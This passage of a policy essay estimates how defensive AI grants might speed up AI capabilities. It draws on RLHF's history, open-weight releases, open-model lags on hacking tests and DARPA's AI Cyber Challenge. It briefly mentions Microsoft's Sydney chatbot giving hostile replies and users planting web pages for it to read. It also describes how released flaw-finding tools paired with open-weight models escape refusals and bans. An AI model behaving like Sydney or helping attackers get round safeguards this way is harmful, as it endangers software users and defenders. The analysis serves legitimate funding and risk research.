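where ln is the natural logarithm. For a gain of 1.1, about the size of RMSNorm's, this gives 14 days. It assumes that the frontier labs adopt the technique at once, that it keeps its full value in their largest models, and that nobody else would have found it.

To estimate a project's expected speed-up before it starts, the funder has to multiply this figure by the chance of success. The result is about 20 minutes per project if one project in 1,000 finds a gain of 1.1, and nearly 7 hours if one in 50 does.

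| Gain | Speed-up if the project succeeds | Expected speed-up at 1 in 1,000 | Expected speed-up at 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 3 days | 4 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 1.1 | 14 days | 20 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 1.35 | 44 days | 1 hour | 21 hours |
| 2 | 102 days | 2.4 hours | 2 days |

The growth rate is uncertain but has only a modest effect on these figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how much better methods contribute, all between about 3 and 4 times a year. Anson Ho, who led the original study, now gives a best guess of 10 times a year in his article for Epoch AI, with a range of 2 to 50, but he includes post-training. The 14 days would become 9 at Ho's best guess and 16 at the 2.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

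Overlap between techniques could matter more. Together, the four changes should have given a gain of 3.55 but gave only 1.33, a loss of more than three-quarters of their value on the logarithmic scale. If a gain of 1.1 shrank by the same proportion when a lab combined it with its other methods, it would be worth about 3 days.

The chance of success makes the most difference, and we can estimate it roughly from the labs' own record. Suppose better methods triple efficiency each year, in steps that each multiply it by 1.1. That makes 11 or 12 steps a year. If the labs spend $50 billion a year on research, each step costs them about $4.3 billion, so $1 million buys about a 1-in-4,300 chance of a step and an expected speed-up of just under 5 minutes. The earlier estimate was 10 minutes because it attributed all the growth in effective compute to research, including the growth from using more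 chips. A $1 million project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing such a step would be about four times as productive as the labs' average, and one with a 1-in-50 chance would be nearly 90 times as productive.

Rare large successes therefore don't refute the estimate from shares of spending, because the estimate is an average that already includes them. Labs also run many experiments that fail and a few whose gains make up for the rest. Their average includes the Transformer and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla rule. Rejecting premise 3 for a particular grant requires a reason to expect that grant to do better than average. Another cheap project's success is such a reason only if the two projects have something relevant in common.

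Muon raises some doubt about premise 3 for independent research on training methods as a whole. Its gain of 1.35 was worth about 44 days. For that kind of research to average only 10 minutes per $1 million, the world would have to spend about $6 billion on it for every success of Muon's size. The real figure is unknown and could easily be lower. But Muon's developers were trying to make training faster, and most defensive projects aren't. The Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed that research is about a tenth as effective when it advances a goal by accident. If that is right, the chance of a 1.1 gain from a $1 million defensive project falls to about 1 in 43,000, and the expected speed-up falls to half a minute.

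### Which defensive projects could beat the average

The reason to expect better results is clearest for new training methods. A method that trains a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests may work just as well for training it to write better code, because the developer only has to change what the method rewards. RLHF is the best-known example. Gains from single techniques also seem to be larger after pretraining than during it. Epoch AI lists a rough 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training innovations were usually equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much computing power. Such gains often apply only to certain tasks, so a fivefold gain on mathematics problems doesn't advance general capability by the eight months the formula gives. Even so, a small part of a gain that large would be more than most pretraining techniques achieve.

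Training data could belong in the same group, since Patel and Han attribute so much of the gain to it. A defensive project might collect thousands of software flaws with expert repairs, in a form a lab could use to train a model in programming. But labs already spend billions on data and practice tasks for their models, according to Epoch AI. A defensive dataset's effect would exceed its share of that spending only if it contained something labs can't easily buy.

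Agent design means connecting a model to tools, breaking a task into steps and checking the results. A small team is at less of a disadvantage here than in pretraining, because it can rent the same frontier model that everyone else uses and test its design on that, instead of guessing whether a result from a tiny model will hold for a large one. It can also afford many experiments. At the average cost per task in the final of DARPA's contest, $150,000 would pay for roughly a thousand attempts. If the foundation's flaw-repair tool depends on a new way of organising long programming tasks, the funder has some reason to expect more than the average effect on general capability. If the design works only for finding flaws, the larger concern is offensive capability, which a compute-equivalent gain in general training doesn't measure.

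The case is weaker for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A general discovery about how models work might help every lab design better ones, but none of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue was interpretability research. This is limited evidence, because he traced only the papers that developers cited and would have missed an idea that reached them indirectly. A funder could reasonably distinguish between a project that tries to detect deception in existing models and one that tries to explain why some models learn faster than others, because a lab could use the explanation to improve its training.

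Projects that only deploy existing models have no such reason. A company that uses an off-the-shelf model to screen synthetic DNA orders, or a charity that uses one to check facts, doesn't train anything and seldom invents a technique that would transfer to other tasks. It spends most of its money on data about its own problem, ordinary software and staff who work with users. Its chance of finding a 1.1 gain in general training is much lower than 1 in 4,300, so even a few minutes per $1 million probably overestimates what its own work adds to general capability.

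## Whether frontier labs would have found the technique anyway

A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 is worth about 14 days of progress if nobody else would have found it. But thousands of people at the frontier labs are looking for similar improvements, so somebody often would have found it anyway. In that case, the effect of the foundation's project depends on its *lead time*, which is how much earlier it found the technique than someone else would have. Even a very valuable technique makes little difference if the lead time is short.

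### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the project finds such a technique and the frontier labs adopt it at once, but one of them would have found it six months later. For those six months, the best models are 14 days ahead of where they would otherwise have been. After that the lead disappears, because the labs would have had the technique by then anyway.

A funder who worries about one particular dangerous capability should therefore ask how likely it is to arrive during the six months. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, the chance is 1 in 10, and the expected speed-up falls from 14 days to 1.4. For a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the technique, the earlier estimate of 20 minutes falls to 2 minutes.

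Large budgets don't guarantee a short lead time. The field took two years to correct the rule that favoured larger models, even though the correction was worth a great deal to anyone paying for a large training run. It took seven years to get from AdamW to Muon. By contrast, the lead time was close to zero for the flaw that maintainers found independently during DARPA's contest.

We should discount the labs' own discoveries in the same way, since their rivals would eventually have made most of them. A short lead time makes a project's effect smaller, but it doesn't show that a dollar spent on defensive work adds less capability than a dollar spent by a lab, as premise 3 requires.

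### What can make a lead last

The field keeps part of its lead if labs use the technique to do more research while they have it. With a gain of 1.1, the same budget covers about 10% more experiments that involve training a model, or about 18 extra days of experiments over six months. Better methods contribute about 44% of the growth in effective compute (ln 3 / ln 12), so the field would still be about 8 days ahead after the original 14-day gap had closed. With λ at 0.5, it would be about 4 days ahead. The lead would be smaller still if progress depends more on researchers' time than on computing power, and larger if better models do much of the research on their successors.

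The investment that a technique attracts can have effects that last beyond the date when another lab would have found it. If the technique turns a model into a product that millions of people want, the company can spend the revenue on chips that stay in use for years, and investors may fund its competitors.

The lead from an early discovery can also shrink. Christiano argues that if safety researchers hold back a useful technique, people will underestimate what AI can do for longer, and change will be faster and more abrupt when they find out. He thinks spending can also rise faster later if it starts from a lower level. He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. If he is right, an early discovery brings forward some progress that would otherwise have come later and more quickly.

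### How OpenAI came to develop RLHF

RLHF is the best-documented case of safety work that may have advanced capabilities. Usually, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano first wrote about the general approach in 2015 and started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble where people couldn't judge the consequences of an action, or where a model behaved well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to be practical, so they weren't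 interested in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on them.

Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it, and the first project was surprisingly successful. In mid-2017, a prototype with an LSTM language model did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

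Ryan Lowe led the work to put the technique into products. This produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which OpenAI announced in early 2022. Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Kara Manke, writing for UC Berkeley, credits its development to a reinforcement learning team led by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

Safety researchers may have influenced capabilities through more than RLHF itself. In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei said that OpenAI had scaled up its language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another founder said the safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasting AI trends would make others take its concerns seriously. Christiano thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is their role in training language models,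 and that RLHF matters less.

### Two estimates of the speed-up

In a defence written a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that RLHF didn't yet matter much to AI companies' revenue, and that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought this also made it more certain that somebody would develop it. He thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

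He later made what he called wild guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.2% to 0.5% of four years is about 3 to 7 days, but he may have derived one from the other. They also agree only if the time gained lasts until powerful AI arrives. If other people would have developed RLHF within a few years and made up the difference, the final effect would be smaller.

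Christiano also guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, but not among the top 10. If 100 people each added 0.3%, they would account for about 30% of progress, which is at least possible. A few days of acceleration is far more than the 10 minutes that $1 million buys today, partly because the field was much smaller then.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any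 consumer app they could recall.

Habryka thought RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck that nobody else was removing. Companies had struggled to sell earlier chatbots because they couldn't reliably stop the chatbots from saying controversial things, and RLHF gave them finer control. He said no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He had been warning people about this for two years, and he recalled Christiano and others replying that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, capability researchers would already be working on it. A funder makes the same assumption when it takes a lab's large budget as proof that the lab would soon have found a technique.

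The disagreement narrowed when they defined their terms. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release, including its other effects, brought it forward by one to four weeks.

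Habryka thought the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment did, and would therefore accelerate it three to five times as much per dollar. The $10 billion would then be equivalent to $30–50 billion of ordinary AI investment. Over a single year with λ at 1, that gives a speed-up of 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and his own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

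| Who made the guess | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

None of the three figures is for RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. All three figures are guesses by two people with a stake in the argument, one of whom was judging his own career. Nobody appears to have published a more rigorous estimate since.

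### Evidence from other chatbots

Comparing two of OpenAI's models gives a rough test of how much RLHF adds. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better, but only modestly. One person who had worked with OpenAI's models on most days for a year thought the big improvement had come earlier, with text-davinci-002. Another had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

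The comparison has problems for both sides. OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the later model may also have had better data. The earlier model also learned from human ratings, and some researchers would call its training a form of RLHF. But both models started from GPT-3.5, which was considerably stronger than GPT-3, so Habryka was wrong to treat RLHF as almost the only change since GPT-3.

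Habryka found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its Bing search engine. Sydney soon attracted attention for hostile and erratic replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney was what a company got from the next-best method, and he didn't think it was a viable product. Branwen added that a model's average score on ordinary tests is a poor guide to how it will behave when people set out to abuse it.

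Another participant thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, and users were trying to plant pages for it to find, a kind of attack ChatGPT did not face. Sydney is only one chatbot, and the account of its training is a guess, so its bad behavior can't show how well a careful company would have done without RLHF.

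Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its easy access, and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. He thought the surprise would have come anyway, probably with GPT-4, which OpenAI released three and a half months later. In that case, ChatGPT's release only brought the investment forward. If an extra $10 billion a year started three and a half months early, the added investment would be about $3 billion. But this argument covers only the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not the effect of developing RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

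He also objected that Habryka's method would assign more than 100% of the credit. The existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, Google's early caution about scaling up language models and the surprising success of Transformers all affected investment in AI. If each gets equally generous credit, the total is many times the variation that needs explaining.

This objection doesn't rule out a $10 billion effect, as Christiano later acknowledged. When many independent factors affect a total, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 such factors could each change it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another participant pointed out that if a company needed both of its founders, each made the difference between the whole company and nothing. A funder deciding on one grant should consider this full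 counterfactual effect, without dividing it among everyone who contributed. But the funder can't add up these effects across grants, because that would count the same progress several times.

TeamDay's *John Schulman*, an interview summary, quotes Schulman as saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the labs took three or four years longer than they needed to, and lead times in that period could have been long. But he was talking about everything that goes into such a model, so his remark doesn't show how long RLHF alone would have taken.

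### A record that lasted nine days

In early 2026 a large lab overtook a much smaller project within days on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This might suggest that the lab would have had the same idea anyway. Each task in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the test, reported that the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The company Poetiq scored 54.0% with a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

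A single independent researcher then beat both by a wide margin. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 attempts at each task from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. In some attempts the model works from text, in some it works from a picture of the grids, and in others it writes a program to do the transformation. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts together and choose the two final answers the test allows.

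This final step matters because on the hardest tasks the models often give the same wrong answer. In Land's own run on 167 public test grids, the judges found seven correct answers that a majority vote would have missed. For one, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, 8 gave another, and only one was right.

A full run cost Land about $2,400 in model fees. He submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced its score of 72.9% on 3 February 2026, nearly 19 percentage points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. By 12 February, Google had upgraded Deep Think, its reasoning mode for difficult problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6%, a score ARC Prize verified. A preview version had scored 45.1%.

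Google did not explain how it got the higher score. It may have trained a better model or given the model more time to think, and it could have done either without thinking of Land's method. It may also have used a similar method of comparing attempts, perhaps since before Land started. A third system reached about the same level with a different method. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), published on 10 February, reports 85.28% on the public tasks for a 350-line Python system that has Opus 4.6 write and run code as it works. Symbolica measured this score itself, and the public tasks may be easier to prepare for than the hidden ones ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

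Land's score was ahead of Google's for nine days from the announcement, or 59 days from his submission. It may never have been ahead if Google already had a stronger system in private. His method could remain useful after losing the record, since Land expects it to raise the scores of stronger models too, though by less as the models improve. If a lab adopted the method and would otherwise have taken a year to think of it, the lab would have it a year earlier.

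Which of these leads matters depends on what the funder fears. If it fears a specific ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of system, the important date is when anyone first gets that ability by any method. If a lab soon does better, that is good evidence that the lead was short. If the funder fears faster general progress, it needs to know about the method itself, such as whether a lab had already developed its own version or whether the method still improves the lab's newest model.

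### What replaceability does to the safety benefit

Critics have argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did nothing for safety if other people would have developed it anyway, and that he is responsible for accelerating AI capabilities if they wouldn't have. One critic concluded that the work was neutral at best.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has this kind of effect. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have made no difference to the arrival of advanced AI, because companies would have done it anyway for other purposes. In the second case, the acceleration would be a drawback, but someone would still have to weigh it against the benefits before calling the work harmful.

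He is right that a project can make a difference even if others would eventually have done the same work. But if others would soon have found the technique anyway, the project's benefit shrinks along with its harm, so replaceability can't by itself turn a harmful project into a good one. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, capabilities were ahead for two years, and safety researchers had two extra years to study what goes wrong when developers train models on human ratings. If they brought it forward by only two months, both effects lasted about a twelfth as long. A funder who estimates the harm by assuming a lab would have found the technique a month later, but estimates the benefit by assuming the safety work would have waited for years, needs a reason for the difference.

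Labs have a strong commercial motive to make their models more helpful and a weaker one to study how the training might fail. A small project could therefore be only slightly ahead of the labs on the capability but far ahead on the safety findings. The same is sometimes true of defensive tools. Christiano's account of RLHF partly fits this description. He expected companies to adopt something like it once it mattered commercially, and he wanted the extra time for harder problems, such as training models on tasks whose results people can't easily judge.

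The extra time helps only if researchers can use it, and his own account weakens his case here. Most of the work that followed RLHF didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have succeeded only with later models. He had expected interesting results from debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, and from breaking hard tasks into easier ones. He thought models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, would be good enough, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller models. Another participant suggested a similar division of labour, in which capability researchers would develop RLHF because their products needed it and safety researchers would work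 on the problems it doesn't solve.

Christiano also thinks safety researchers changed how the work was done. He says it was good to push people towards a clean, flexible method with a reward that developers can adjust, instead of an improvised one. Some critics believe this made things worse, and that it would have been safer to keep using models that only predict text and steer them with carefully chosen prompts. Christiano replies that labs would not have avoided reinforcement learning just because nobody had thought of applying it to language models. If he's right, safety researchers can't have done much harm by introducing it, but they also have a weaker claim to have improved what the labs did.

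## Open releases and the number of people who use them

Premise 4 is that a grant's effect on capability is limited to the project's own work. That may be true if the foundation's team keeps its flaw-repair tool private and uses it to fix other people's software. If the team publishes the tool, thousands of people can run it, and its $1 million cost is a poor guide to what they will do with it. The effect then depends on who uses the tool and what they could have done without it.

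### What a release saves its users

A project can release model weights, a dataset, code or a written description of a method. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who downloads them can skip the training. GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in February 2022, took 1,830 hours (about 11 weeks) to train. The paper *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) notes that people could run the finished model on two gaming graphics cards. Users who have a model's weights can also remove its safety controls or train it further for a particular task, and no company can cut off their access, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out.

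A dataset saves the work of collecting and cleaning text, but its users still have to pay for training. Code saves engineering time, and people can often run it without understanding how it works. A written method saves readers only the search for the idea. They still have to implement it, which may take skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

Released weights are most useful to people who can't train a model of their own, and nearly useless to a frontier lab that already has a better one. A new training method is of little use to a criminal with a laptop, but a frontier lab can test it and use it in its next model, even if it cost as little to discover as the Muon optimizer.

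### Frontier advance and diffusion

A release advances the frontier if it helps frontier labs build better models sooner. It can also cause *diffusion*, the spread of an existing capability, by helping weaker developers catch up or giving attackers an ability they lacked. Frontier labs' spending is a sensible comparison for judging an advance at the frontier, but it has little to do with diffusion.

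Suppose a release saves its users $1 million of work. For frontier labs that together spend $50 billion a year on research, that equals about 10 minutes of spending. For a company that spends $20 million a year, it is a twentieth of the budget, and with λ at 1 the company gets about 18 days ahead. The company's gain would be no smaller if OpenAI doubled its spending. An attacker may have no research budget. If a criminal group could never have built a flaw-finding system itself, the funder needs to know when the group would have got a similar one from somebody else.

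| Who uses the release | What to compare it with | Effect of saving $1 million of work |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Their research spending, about $50 billion a year | 10 minutes |
| A weaker developer | Its own budget, for example $20 million a year | 18 days for that developer |
| An attacker | When a similar tool would be available anyway | From nothing to several months or more |

### How far open models trail closed ones

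Attackers and weaker developers can already download some very capable models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, on an index that combines many tests; its earlier estimate was three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

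In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, which included attacking websites and breaking encryption, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier even when it was released, so V4-Pro's gap on this test was more than seven months.

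If the gap stays the same, an ability that only closed models have today will be publicly available in 4 to 7 months whatever the foundation does, so a defensive release can bring that date forward by roughly that much at most. A release that is no better than what people can already download hardly changes the date. Still, four months is about 17,500 times the 10 minutes estimated from the grant's share of spending.

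A $1 million project couldn't get close to this limit by training its own model from scratch, but it might get part of the way by improving a free one. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. A defensive team that trained GLM-5.2 to find software flaws would be doing this tuning, and if it published the result, attackers could use it too. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. If the team's release gave attackers those abilities a month earlier, defenders would lose between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

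The gap may have widened since the models that AISI used for comparison came out. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web programs, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

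The limit is also reliable only if the tests closely match what is released. General models will probably catch up on common hacking tasks, but there may be nobody else about to publish a particular collection of unpatched flaws or a dataset on dangerous pathogens. Without such a release, the material might not become public for many years.

The argument that a release is harmless because someone else will soon publish something similar is also partly circular. Open models are close behind partly because developers keep publishing weights, data and methods. If each developer accepts the argument, their releases together keep the gap short.

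### EleutherAI's releases

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. EleutherAI says it released the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of that year, the language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Biderman, the lead scientist on GPT-NeoX-20B, told the US Senate that three of the group's models were each the largest open-source language model in the world when released. The members were volunteers using donated computing power, so anyone estimating the group's effect from its budget would have expected almost none.

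Many people worried that the releases were unsafe. When GPT-J came out, InfoQ (2021) reported that co-founder Connor Leahy had posted a justification on EleutherAI's blog. The group argued that important safety research, especially on what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI had expected a lead of at most about six months over anyone who copied it, and several well-funded organisations had since built large models of their own. But EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

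The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B gives two reasons why the release would contribute little to capabilities research. The organisations pushing capabilities hardest already had more powerful models, and they already knew the most important thing, that making language models larger works.

Both are good reasons to think the weights didn't advance the frontier, but they don't apply to diffusion. Black, Biderman and colleagues expected the release to help mainly people with less money and infrastructure, and they saw this as a benefit. Other organisations had built large models, but most of them kept the weights private. The best available comparison is therefore with the next-largest models that anyone could download, which had about 13 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than one of these on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four, with no clear difference on the other six. The release therefore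 gave the public a somewhat better model than it already had.

EleutherAI also argued that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that these actors could build such a model themselves. The argument is plausible for governments that want to produce propaganda, but less convincing for hacking tools, because a small criminal group that could never train a model can still shut down a hospital's computers.

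The Pile is a harder case, because a lab with a better model may still want better data. It contains 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, court opinions and computer code. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) trained models of the same design on equal amounts of text from the Pile and from two collections of web pages. The model trained on the Pile was better at predicting Wikipedia articles and about as good at predicting the last word of a passage. It was much better at predicting code and academic writing, as expected, since its training data included more of both. Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on each part of the Pile and found that it did poorly on research papers and code. OpenAI, like everyone else, could see from these results what kinds of text GPT-3's training had lacked.

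The Pile saved other developers a lot of work. C4, the closest public alternative of similar size, took so much computing to prepare that its maintainers recommended a distributed cloud service. Gao and colleagues accepted that their dataset "could potentially accelerate AI timelines", and hoped that documenting its contents carefully would encourage other developers to be careful too. They also argued that stopping AI development was nearly impossible and that researchers could make AI safe only by building and testing systems.

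By early 2022 the Pile was widely used to train advanced models, according to CoreWeave, the cloud company that donated the computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B. CoreWeave named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as one of the users. EleutherAI had listed the academy's Wudao 2.0 among the models that showed well-funded organisations could build such systems without its help. If the academy used the Pile for Wudao, it did have some help from EleutherAI. But it could presumably have collected its own text, so the Pile probably saved it months of work at most.

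Open releases also benefited safety research. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper cites several studies that depended on earlier public models, including work on how models memorise their training text and on how removing duplicate text protects people's privacy. Outsiders could not have done much of this with GPT-3, because they had to pay to use it and could not see its training data.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

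DARPA made open release a condition of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which used real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals, power plants and water systems depend on. Teams scored points for proving that a flaw existed, repairing it and judging whether bug reports were correct, with extra credit for speed and accuracy.

In the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws. In the final a year later, they found 86%, and DARPA reports that they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Commercial language models also improved that year, so the teams' own ideas probably account for only part of the gain. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million. The security company Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place, and Theori won $1.5 million for third.

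In addition to these prizes, Trail of Bits received $2 million to refine its system before the final, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. If all seven finalists received the same amount, DARPA and its partner agency spent about $31 million on awards and prizes. That total includes an initial $7 million for small companies and a later $1.4 million for putting the systems into use. By the formula based on frontier spending, $31 million corresponds to about 5.4 hours of general progress.

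Attackers can now get the results of that spending for free. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost of running all seven systems in the final at $359,000, or about $51,000 per team, with less than a quarter of the total spent on language models. The $152 per task is an average over successes of every kind, including patches and assessments of bug reports, so it isn't the cost of finding a new flaw. Dividing the full $359,000 by the 72 distinct flaws the systems found, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. An attacker would probably pay less, because the seven teams often looked for the same flaws.

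The systems were also better at finding some flaws than at repairing them. CyberScoop reported that, of the 18 real flaws, the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, an older language common in operating systems and network equipment. An attacker running the same software on other C programs might find flaws that defenders would have to repair by hand.

Four of the teams published their systems on the day DARPA announced the winners. According to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), all seven systems were public by 22 September 2025, about six weeks after the final. The organisers also planned to publish the test programs and records of how the systems performed, which would help anyone trying to improve them.

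The systems were not easy for defenders to use at first, so the organisers spent more money to change that. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that teams could claim the additional $1.4 million only by showing that they had used their technology in critical infrastructure. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes a later project, OSS-CRS, in which Team Atlanta is working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to make such systems practical outside the contest. This is evidence of serious effort to reach defenders, but it does not show how many programs have become safer as a result.

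Use by attackers is harder to observe because people can download the code without telling anyone what they do with it. If nobody had reported an attack that used these systems, that would be only weak evidence that none had happened.

The release may also have become more useful to attackers since 2025. The finalists built their systems around models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those models can refuse dangerous requests, and the companies can ban customers. But anyone who has the code can try connecting it to an open-weight model. Axios reports that one such model, GLM-5.2, matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep. A funder who considered only the models available in August 2025 would have missed this, and DARPA can't withdraw the code now.

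### When a release changes little

Most releases never attract many users. Suppose a project has a 1-in-100 chance of producing a dataset that 100 small developers adopt, and that each saves $200,000. A success would save $20 million, 20 times the $1 million grant, but the expected saving is only $200,000. Premise 4 could therefore be a fair approximation for an ordinary project whose code nobody else is likely to run, but it is a poor one for a project like the AI Cyber Challenge, where the funder pays people to spread the results and has good reason to expect them to succeed.

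Defenders of open release also point out that frontier labs may already have better versions of whatever a small project publishes. This is usually true of weights, and outsiders can easily check by testing the labs' products, but it is much harder to know for training methods and data. If the labs already have a method, publishing it can't advance the frontier, but it can still help everyone behind them. Publication might speed up a weaker developer by months because the labs had kept the method secret.

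Defenders can download a release as easily as attackers can. A program's maintainers can also run a flaw-finder on every new version before publishing it, while attackers have to wait until it is out. AISI notes that open models also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines and rely on a model that no company can change or discontinue. But defenders gain only if they fix the flaws they find and their users install the update. The foundation's team could give them a head start by running the tool on important programs and sending the maintainers patches before publishing the tool's code. This would protect only the programs the team had time to check.

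### What labs take without publishing

Frontier labs can use everything that small projects publish, but they no longer publish much of what they learn themselves. A public discovery is more valuable to the field than a secret one of the same size because every lab can use it. If OpenAI finds a better training method and keeps it secret, only OpenAI's models improve. This is another reason to measure a defensive project against one lab's research budget, as in the earlier estimate of 21 minutes, which used only OpenAI's spending.

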